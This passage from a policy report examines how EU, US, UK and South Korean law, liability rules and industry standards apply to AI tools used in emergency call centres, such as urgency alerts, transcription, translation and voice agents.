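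Contracts can set a minimum uptime, but the period over which it is measured matters. A target of 99.9% over a year allows 8.8 hours of downtime, so a vendor could have an outage as long as Microsoft's and still meet it. Over a 30-day month, the same percentage allows 43 minutes. A refund for missing the target doesn't help callers during an outage, so the contract should also require the vendor to warn the centre immediately and route calls to staff automatically.

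If a supplier replaces the language model behind an agent overnight, the agent may start ending calls that it used to transfer. An uptime report would not show this problem, because the system never went down. A centre could require notice of such changes, test the new version on staged emergency calls before it goes live, and keep the right to go back to the old one.

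## What do laws, regulators and standards bodies require?

The European Union's AI law explicitly covers emergency calls, but its main duties for them don't begin until December 2027. The United States has no federal rule written for AI in 911 centres. Older American laws on disability, medical devices, recording and negligence still apply, but it is unclear how most of them apply to software that answers or assesses a call.

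### Which tools the EU law covers

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(d) includes systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", dispatch emergency services or prioritise dispatches, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers and users have extra duties.

The EU AI Act does not define an emergency call. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) use a definition from EU telecoms law, under which an emergency call is a communication with a call centre to request and receive emergency relief. This includes text messages and video as well as voice calls.

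The Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them.

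### What the supplier and the call centre must do

The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service, and the "deployer", which uses it. A call centre is normally the deployer, but a centre that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer. The provider's duties below come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

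The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them as far as technically feasible. For an urgency alert, foreseeable misuse could include a call-taker no longer asking about breathing because no alert has appeared. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

The training and test data must represent the people and places the system is for, so a model trained on Danish calls would need more work before a Spanish centre could use it. The provider must also look for biases in the data that could affect safety or cause discrimination.

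The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups. The Act sets no minimum and leaves the choice of measure open, which matters a great deal for rare emergencies. In the Copenhagen trial, the software classified 97.3% of calls correctly. A program that never raised an alert would have scored 99.3%, because so few of the calls were cardiac arrests. A centre should therefore ask for sensitivity and positive predictive value as well as accuracy.

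**Human oversight.** Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Swedish ambulance trial suggests this is difficult, because staff followed low-confidence advice almost as often as other advice, despite the colour coding.

The system must log events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Logs that included every prompt and what the dispatcher did next would supply some of the information missing in Seattle.

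For most systems under point 5(d), the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector, and registers the system in an EU database.

Under the EU AI Act, the centre must follow the system's instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep the logs that the centre controls. It must tell its staff before introducing the system, and inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The Act doesn't require an announcement at the start of each call, so a public notice might be enough, but no court has settled this.

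Public authorities must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what the centre will do if something goes wrong. If the system depends on speech recognition, the assessment should cover callers whose accents the software recognises poorly.

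None of these duties requires proof that patients do better. An alert like Copenhagen's could probably meet them despite showing no significant benefit in its trial. EU medical-device law does require clinical evidence of a device's benefits, as well as its safety.

### Four products on the boundary

A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it meets two conditions. It must pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision, and it must fit one of four descriptions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health or behaviour, never qualifies for the exemption. Software that scored callers on their previous 911 calls would probably be excluded for this reason.

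A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

The European Commission has published draft examples that settle two of the four products below and leave two open.

| Product | Closest draft example | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency alert | Assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
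| Live transcript | Transcription of unclear calls, with keywords picked out | Outside point 5(d) |
| Call translation | Translation of applications for public benefits | Probably outside or exempt, but open to challenge |
| Voice agent on a non-emergency line | Mental health crisis chatbot (high-risk); appointment booking (outside) | High-risk if it decides which calls are emergencies |

The example for the urgency alert closely resembles the Copenhagen software. A supplier would probably not succeed in arguing that such an alert has no material influence, even by citing the trial's result. The classification depends on what a system is for, and nobody would buy an alert that wasn't meant to influence decisions. The Commission also classes software that only sorts waiting calls as high-risk, even when a person makes the final decision.

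A transcript falls outside point 5(d) because it helps the call-taker evaluate the call but does not itself evaluate it. Point 5(d) does cover software that listens for keywords "that might indicate a medical emergency", but not software that transcribes keywords. A tool that highlights the word "knife" in a transcript might or might not be covered, but it would almost certainly be high-risk if it also moved the call up the queue.

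This distinction doesn't depend on how much harm a tool could do. A transcript that drops the "no" from "no respira" ("isn't breathing") can mislead a call-taker as badly as a wrong alert, yet the transcription tool's supplier has none of the high-risk duties.

No draft example covers translating a live emergency call. The Commission exempts the translation of benefit applications because it regards this as a necessary step that doesn't decide the outcome. The same reasoning could apply to calls. But another exemption, for software that summarises a conversation with an applicant, depends on an official being present and able to check the summary. A call-taker who doesn't speak the caller's language can't check a translation in that way. The case for exempting call translation is therefore stronger if an interpreter soon joins the call, as in New Orleans, than if the software does all the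 translating.

A voice agent for non-emergency calls must first work out that the caller has no emergency. The Commission treats sorting calls into life-threatening and other cases as classification, so suppliers probably couldn't avoid the high-risk category by arguing that a noise complaint isn't an emergency call. A tool like New Orleans' crash filter would probably be high-risk in Europe too, since it decides which callers to an emergency number may hang up. An agent that only answers questions about rubbish collection on a separate line is closer to the appointment-booking example.

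Some tools fall under other parts of the Act:

- **Automated call reviews.** Annex III separately lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so software that scores call-takers is likely to be high-risk even though it never affects a live call.
- **Emotion detection.** Software that infers a caller's anxiety from their voice, as Salem's agent reportedly can, would be high-risk as an emotion-recognition system. The Act bans using such systems on employees, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that CISA describes in North Central Texas flags call-takers who have handled several tragic calls. Counting calls in this way would not be emotion recognition, but measuring stress in a call-taker's voice would.
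- **Training simulators.** These fall outside point 5(d), because they do not handle real calls.

Under the EU AI Act, a voice agent of any risk class must make clear that it is a machine unless that is obvious. The exception for crime-fighting systems does not cover those that the public uses to report crimes, so a police voice agent that takes such reports must also comply. These transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendment to the Act did not postpone them, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

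### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU adopted an amendment delaying them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A cardiac arrest alert may count as a medical device. If it also needs an outside inspection under medical-device law, the draft guidelines place it in the product category. Their wording is that it is "also" high-risk on that basis, so there is some doubt about which date applies.

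Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the official wording on systems already on the market before the start date. The rules cover these systems only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A public call centre in Denmark that starts using an urgency alert in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply, unless the supplier redesigns the alert. A product that first goes on sale in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. Centres and suppliers therefore have a reason to rush purchases through before the rules apply to new products, and to avoid major changes afterwards. Replacing the language model behind a tool might end the grace period, but the rule sets no threshold for how large a change has to be.

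One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* advises emergency services to review their practices, which centres can do without waiting for the standards.

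### What applies in the United States

No federal rule appears to set accuracy, testing or oversight requirements for AI in 911 centres. States, counties and cities run the centres, and the FCC regulates the companies that connect calls to them. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires safeguards for high-impact AI, but only when federal agencies use it.

The FCC's reliability rules, like its location and routing rules, apply only to the network. Companies that provide 911 routing or location services must certify each year that they take reasonable steps to provide backup power, separate circuits and network monitoring. When an outage could affect 911, the provider must notify the affected centres within 30 minutes of discovering it. Neither rule would normally cover the failure of a voice agent on the non-emergency line.

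Federal guidance leaves the decisions to the centres. CISA says they "should" write an AI implementation plan and consider a risk assessment as part of their planning to keep services running in a crisis. NTIA calls for national action to define standards and build in cybersecurity. In September 2026 a House subcommittee considered a bill to study AI's effects on the security of telecoms networks, according to APCO International. The bill would not set rules for call centres.

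#### Medical-device law

Software intended to help diagnose a disease can be a medical device under US federal law. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support tools, but only if they advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. A product similar to the Copenhagen software, sold to American centres for recognising cardiac arrest, would probably not qualify, because many American call-takers are not health professionals and the Copenhagen software did not explain its alerts. Ordinary transcription software is unlikely to count as a medical device.

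#### State laws on AI, certification and recording

The most directly relevant state AI law is Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which since January 2026 has required government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI. This requirement would cover the non-emergency bot El Paso County has planned, but not an alert that only a call-taker sees, because the caller does not interact with it.

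Certification laws apply to people. Florida requires 911 call-takers to complete at least 232 hours of training and pass an exam, but a voice agent needs no equivalent qualification. These laws could still limit what a centre delegates to software if a state decided that only certified staff may answer 911 calls.

Call-recording laws predate AI and can be hard to apply to it. Federal law allows a call to be recorded if one party consents, while some states require everyone's consent but make exceptions for emergency services. Florida's exception covers 911 and non-emergency numbers "staffed by trained dispatchers", and it is debatable whether that includes a line that software answers. A recorded notice at the start of the call would avoid the problem, because callers who continue after hearing it have generally consented.

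Live transcription also raises the question of eavesdropping, because the supplier's software receives the call. In 2025 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed over Google software that monitored companies' customer service calls, reasoning that Google could be an outside eavesdropper if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. The case did not involve a 911 centre, and public agencies may have exemptions, but it gives centres another reason to ban suppliers from reusing recordings.

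#### Disability and language

Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act impose some of the clearest duties. They require 911 services to give direct access to people who use text telephones. They also cover non-emergency lines. If a public body uses an automated system to receive and direct calls, that system must communicate effectively in real time with people who use text telephones or relay services. In a relay call, an operator or software converts between text or sign language and speech, which causes delays. If a voice agent treated such a delay as silence and hung up, the centre would be in breach.

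The main law for callers with limited English is the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination based on national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Agencies have long interpreted it to require these programmes to take reasonable steps to provide language help. In 2025 the president revoked an order on such help, but the Act did not change.

A 2024 federal health department rule is more specific, though it applies only to federally funded health programmes. It requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when accuracy is essential. During a live call, the translator would have to join the call to do that. An ambulance service covered by the rule would therefore be much less likely to break it by using software as a stopgap than as a replacement for interpreters.

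### Who is liable for a mishandled call?

The US Constitution generally gives people no right to protection by the emergency services, so most lawsuits rely on state law. Many states protect centres from claims over ordinary negligence, and courts often hold that centres owe a duty to the public as a whole, not to any one caller. A call-taker's promise of help can create a duty to that caller.

Software that fills in the wrong address for an emergency call could lead to the kind of claim that New York's highest court upheld in 1983. Amalia De Long had called 911 in 1976 from a suburb of Buffalo, New York, to report a burglar, and was told that help would come right away. The call-taker wrote down the wrong house number and assumed she was in Buffalo, and the burglar killed her. The court upheld an award of $800,000 to her family because she had relied on the promise of help.

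Washington State's supreme court reached a similar conclusion in 2023, holding that Seattle owed a duty to a couple who had rung 911. Crews responding to a heart attack had gone to the wrong address. The ruling could matter for the nurse-line prompts, although nobody appears to have sued over one.

Who would pay is less clear if AI contributed to the error. The centre might blame the supplier, which might reply that a person made the final decision. Federal law gives centres and their vendors at least as much protection from liability for mobile calls as state law gives them for landline calls, which varies by state. No American court appears to have decided whether a call-taker is negligent for ignoring a correct alert or following a wrong one. Until one does, the contract between the centre and its supplier may largely determine who pays.

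In the EU, a revised product liability directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which would help a family that has no access to the software's logs.

### The United Kingdom and South Korea

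Britain has no equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk systems. The strongest controls are on medical calls. In England, NHS clinical safety standards apply to both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the NHS body that uses it. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough. Police control rooms have no similar AI-specific duty, though equality and data protection law apply to both medical and police calls.

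In 2024 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, fined BT £17.5 million after a fault the previous year prevented nearly 14,000 attempted emergency calls from connecting. The duty to connect emergency calls falls on the network company, as it does in the United States, and does not cover the quality of the advice a call-taker sees on screen.

British courts treat ambulance and police services differently. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that an ambulance service owes a duty of care once it accepts a call, and that the service was liable for an unexplained delay. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim over a 999 call from a woman whose former partner then killed her. A phone mast had routed her call to a neighbouring force, whose call-taker did not hear her say that he had threatened to kill her.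 When the neighbouring force passed the case on, South Wales Police gave it a lower priority. Her family could still pursue a claim under human rights law.

Better routing or an accurate transcript might have helped her. But if an AI tool had made the same mistakes, her family would have faced the same obstacle in suing the police for negligence.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human oversight and notice to users for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and some decisions by public bodies. It does not single out emergency calls, so suppliers have to work out whether a tool that judges urgency falls into one of the broader categories.

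### Which standards bind anyone?

APCO and NENA write standards, such as NENA's 15-second answering standard, but cannot enforce them. A standard becomes binding when a state puts it into law, a funder makes it a condition of a grant, or a centre writes it into a contract. Courts can also consider it in negligence cases as evidence of what a careful centre would do.

APCO announced its AI standard in October 2025 but does not appear to have published it yet. The standard will cover training, cybersecurity, ethics, law and mental health support (APCO International's *APCO Seeks Working Group Members*). A revised APCO and NENA standard on quality assurance includes expanded guidance on AI and automation (APCO International's *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance*).

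Other documents are only advisory. NENA's *Managing and Monitoring NG9‑1‑1 Information Document Now Available* states that its guide to running NG9‑1‑1 networks contains no requirements. *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025), from NASEMSO, the association of state emergency medical services officials, urges caution, particularly when AI is used to document and analyse patient care.

APCO also has a commercial interest in the tools its standard will cover. In 2026 it agreed to put its call-taking protocols into an AI assistant sold by GovWorx. Its partnership with iCERT promotes responsible use, but began from a shared concern that the known risks of AI "may inhibit its broad adoption" (APCO International's *APCO and iCERT Come Together to Promote AI in Emergency Response*). Writing a usable standard requires practical experience, but a standard from these bodies cannot replace an independent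 regulator.

### Binding rules or local discretion?

Callers can't choose a centre with safer software. Small centres would struggle to test a supplier's claims, and each would have to repeat the same work. Transform911's *Strengthening Data and Tech Standards* calls for uniform minimum data standards and openness about the algorithms in emergency software. Voluntary advice can have little effect, as with Seattle's 2019 memo, which apparently led to almost no action.

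Supporters of binding rules also worry about incompatible systems. Jeremy DeMar of the 911 supplier Intrado warned in Telecompetitor's *Predicting Developments in Next Generation 911 Services* that "patchwork deployment without coordinated state oversight" threatens cybersecurity and compatibility. He was arguing for state coordination rather than a single federal law.

Local discretion has advantages too. A two-person rural centre and a city with a nurse line need different tools, and a rule written for one could be useless or unaffordable for the other. Delaying helpful software can also harm callers by making them wait longer. NTIA warns that slow adoption will widen the technology gap between centres. The EU's experience supports some of these concerns, since it passed its law before the technical standards were ready and then had to postpone the law.

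Detailed rules can also cover too much or too little, as the treatment of transcripts suggests. The EU can correct such mistakes because its Commission must consider every year whether the list of high-risk systems needs changing, according to a Council of the EU document. A centre that writes its own policy can adjust faster, but only if it measures its errors.

Binding rules are easiest to justify for measurement and reporting. A state could require every centre to publish its tools' error rates and report serious failures, but let each centre choose which tools to buy. Centres could then learn from one another's mistakes. This would take staff time, and small centres might need help with the audits, but legislators would not have to predict which technology works best.

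### Duties before, during and after use

Under the EU Act, a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. The centre must tell the provider and the regulator immediately. The provider must report to the regulator within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 if someone has died. A centre can report harm only if it finds out about it, and Seattle's fire department might not, because it doesn't track the callers it transfers.

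The table lists the main duties. Those in the first two rows apply from December 2027, subject to the grace period for older systems.

| Who | Before deployment | During use | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a high-risk system in the EU | Manage risks, test, document, check compliance and register | Monitor performance and keep logs | Correct or withdraw the system; report serious incidents |
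| Public call centre in the EU | Assess effects on fundamental rights; inform staff | Oversee the system, keep logs and inform people affected | Tell the supplier and regulator immediately |
| Company providing 911 network services in the US | Build the network to meet FCC reliability rules | Certify reliability every year | Notify affected centres within 30 minutes |
| 911 centre in the US | Check disability, civil rights, recording and state AI laws; no federal AI test | Keep lines accessible; disclose AI where state law requires it | No general federal duty to report an AI error |
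| NHS ambulance service in England | Appoint a clinical safety officer and write a safety case | Keep the hazard log up to date | Tell the patient or family if a safety incident caused significant harm |
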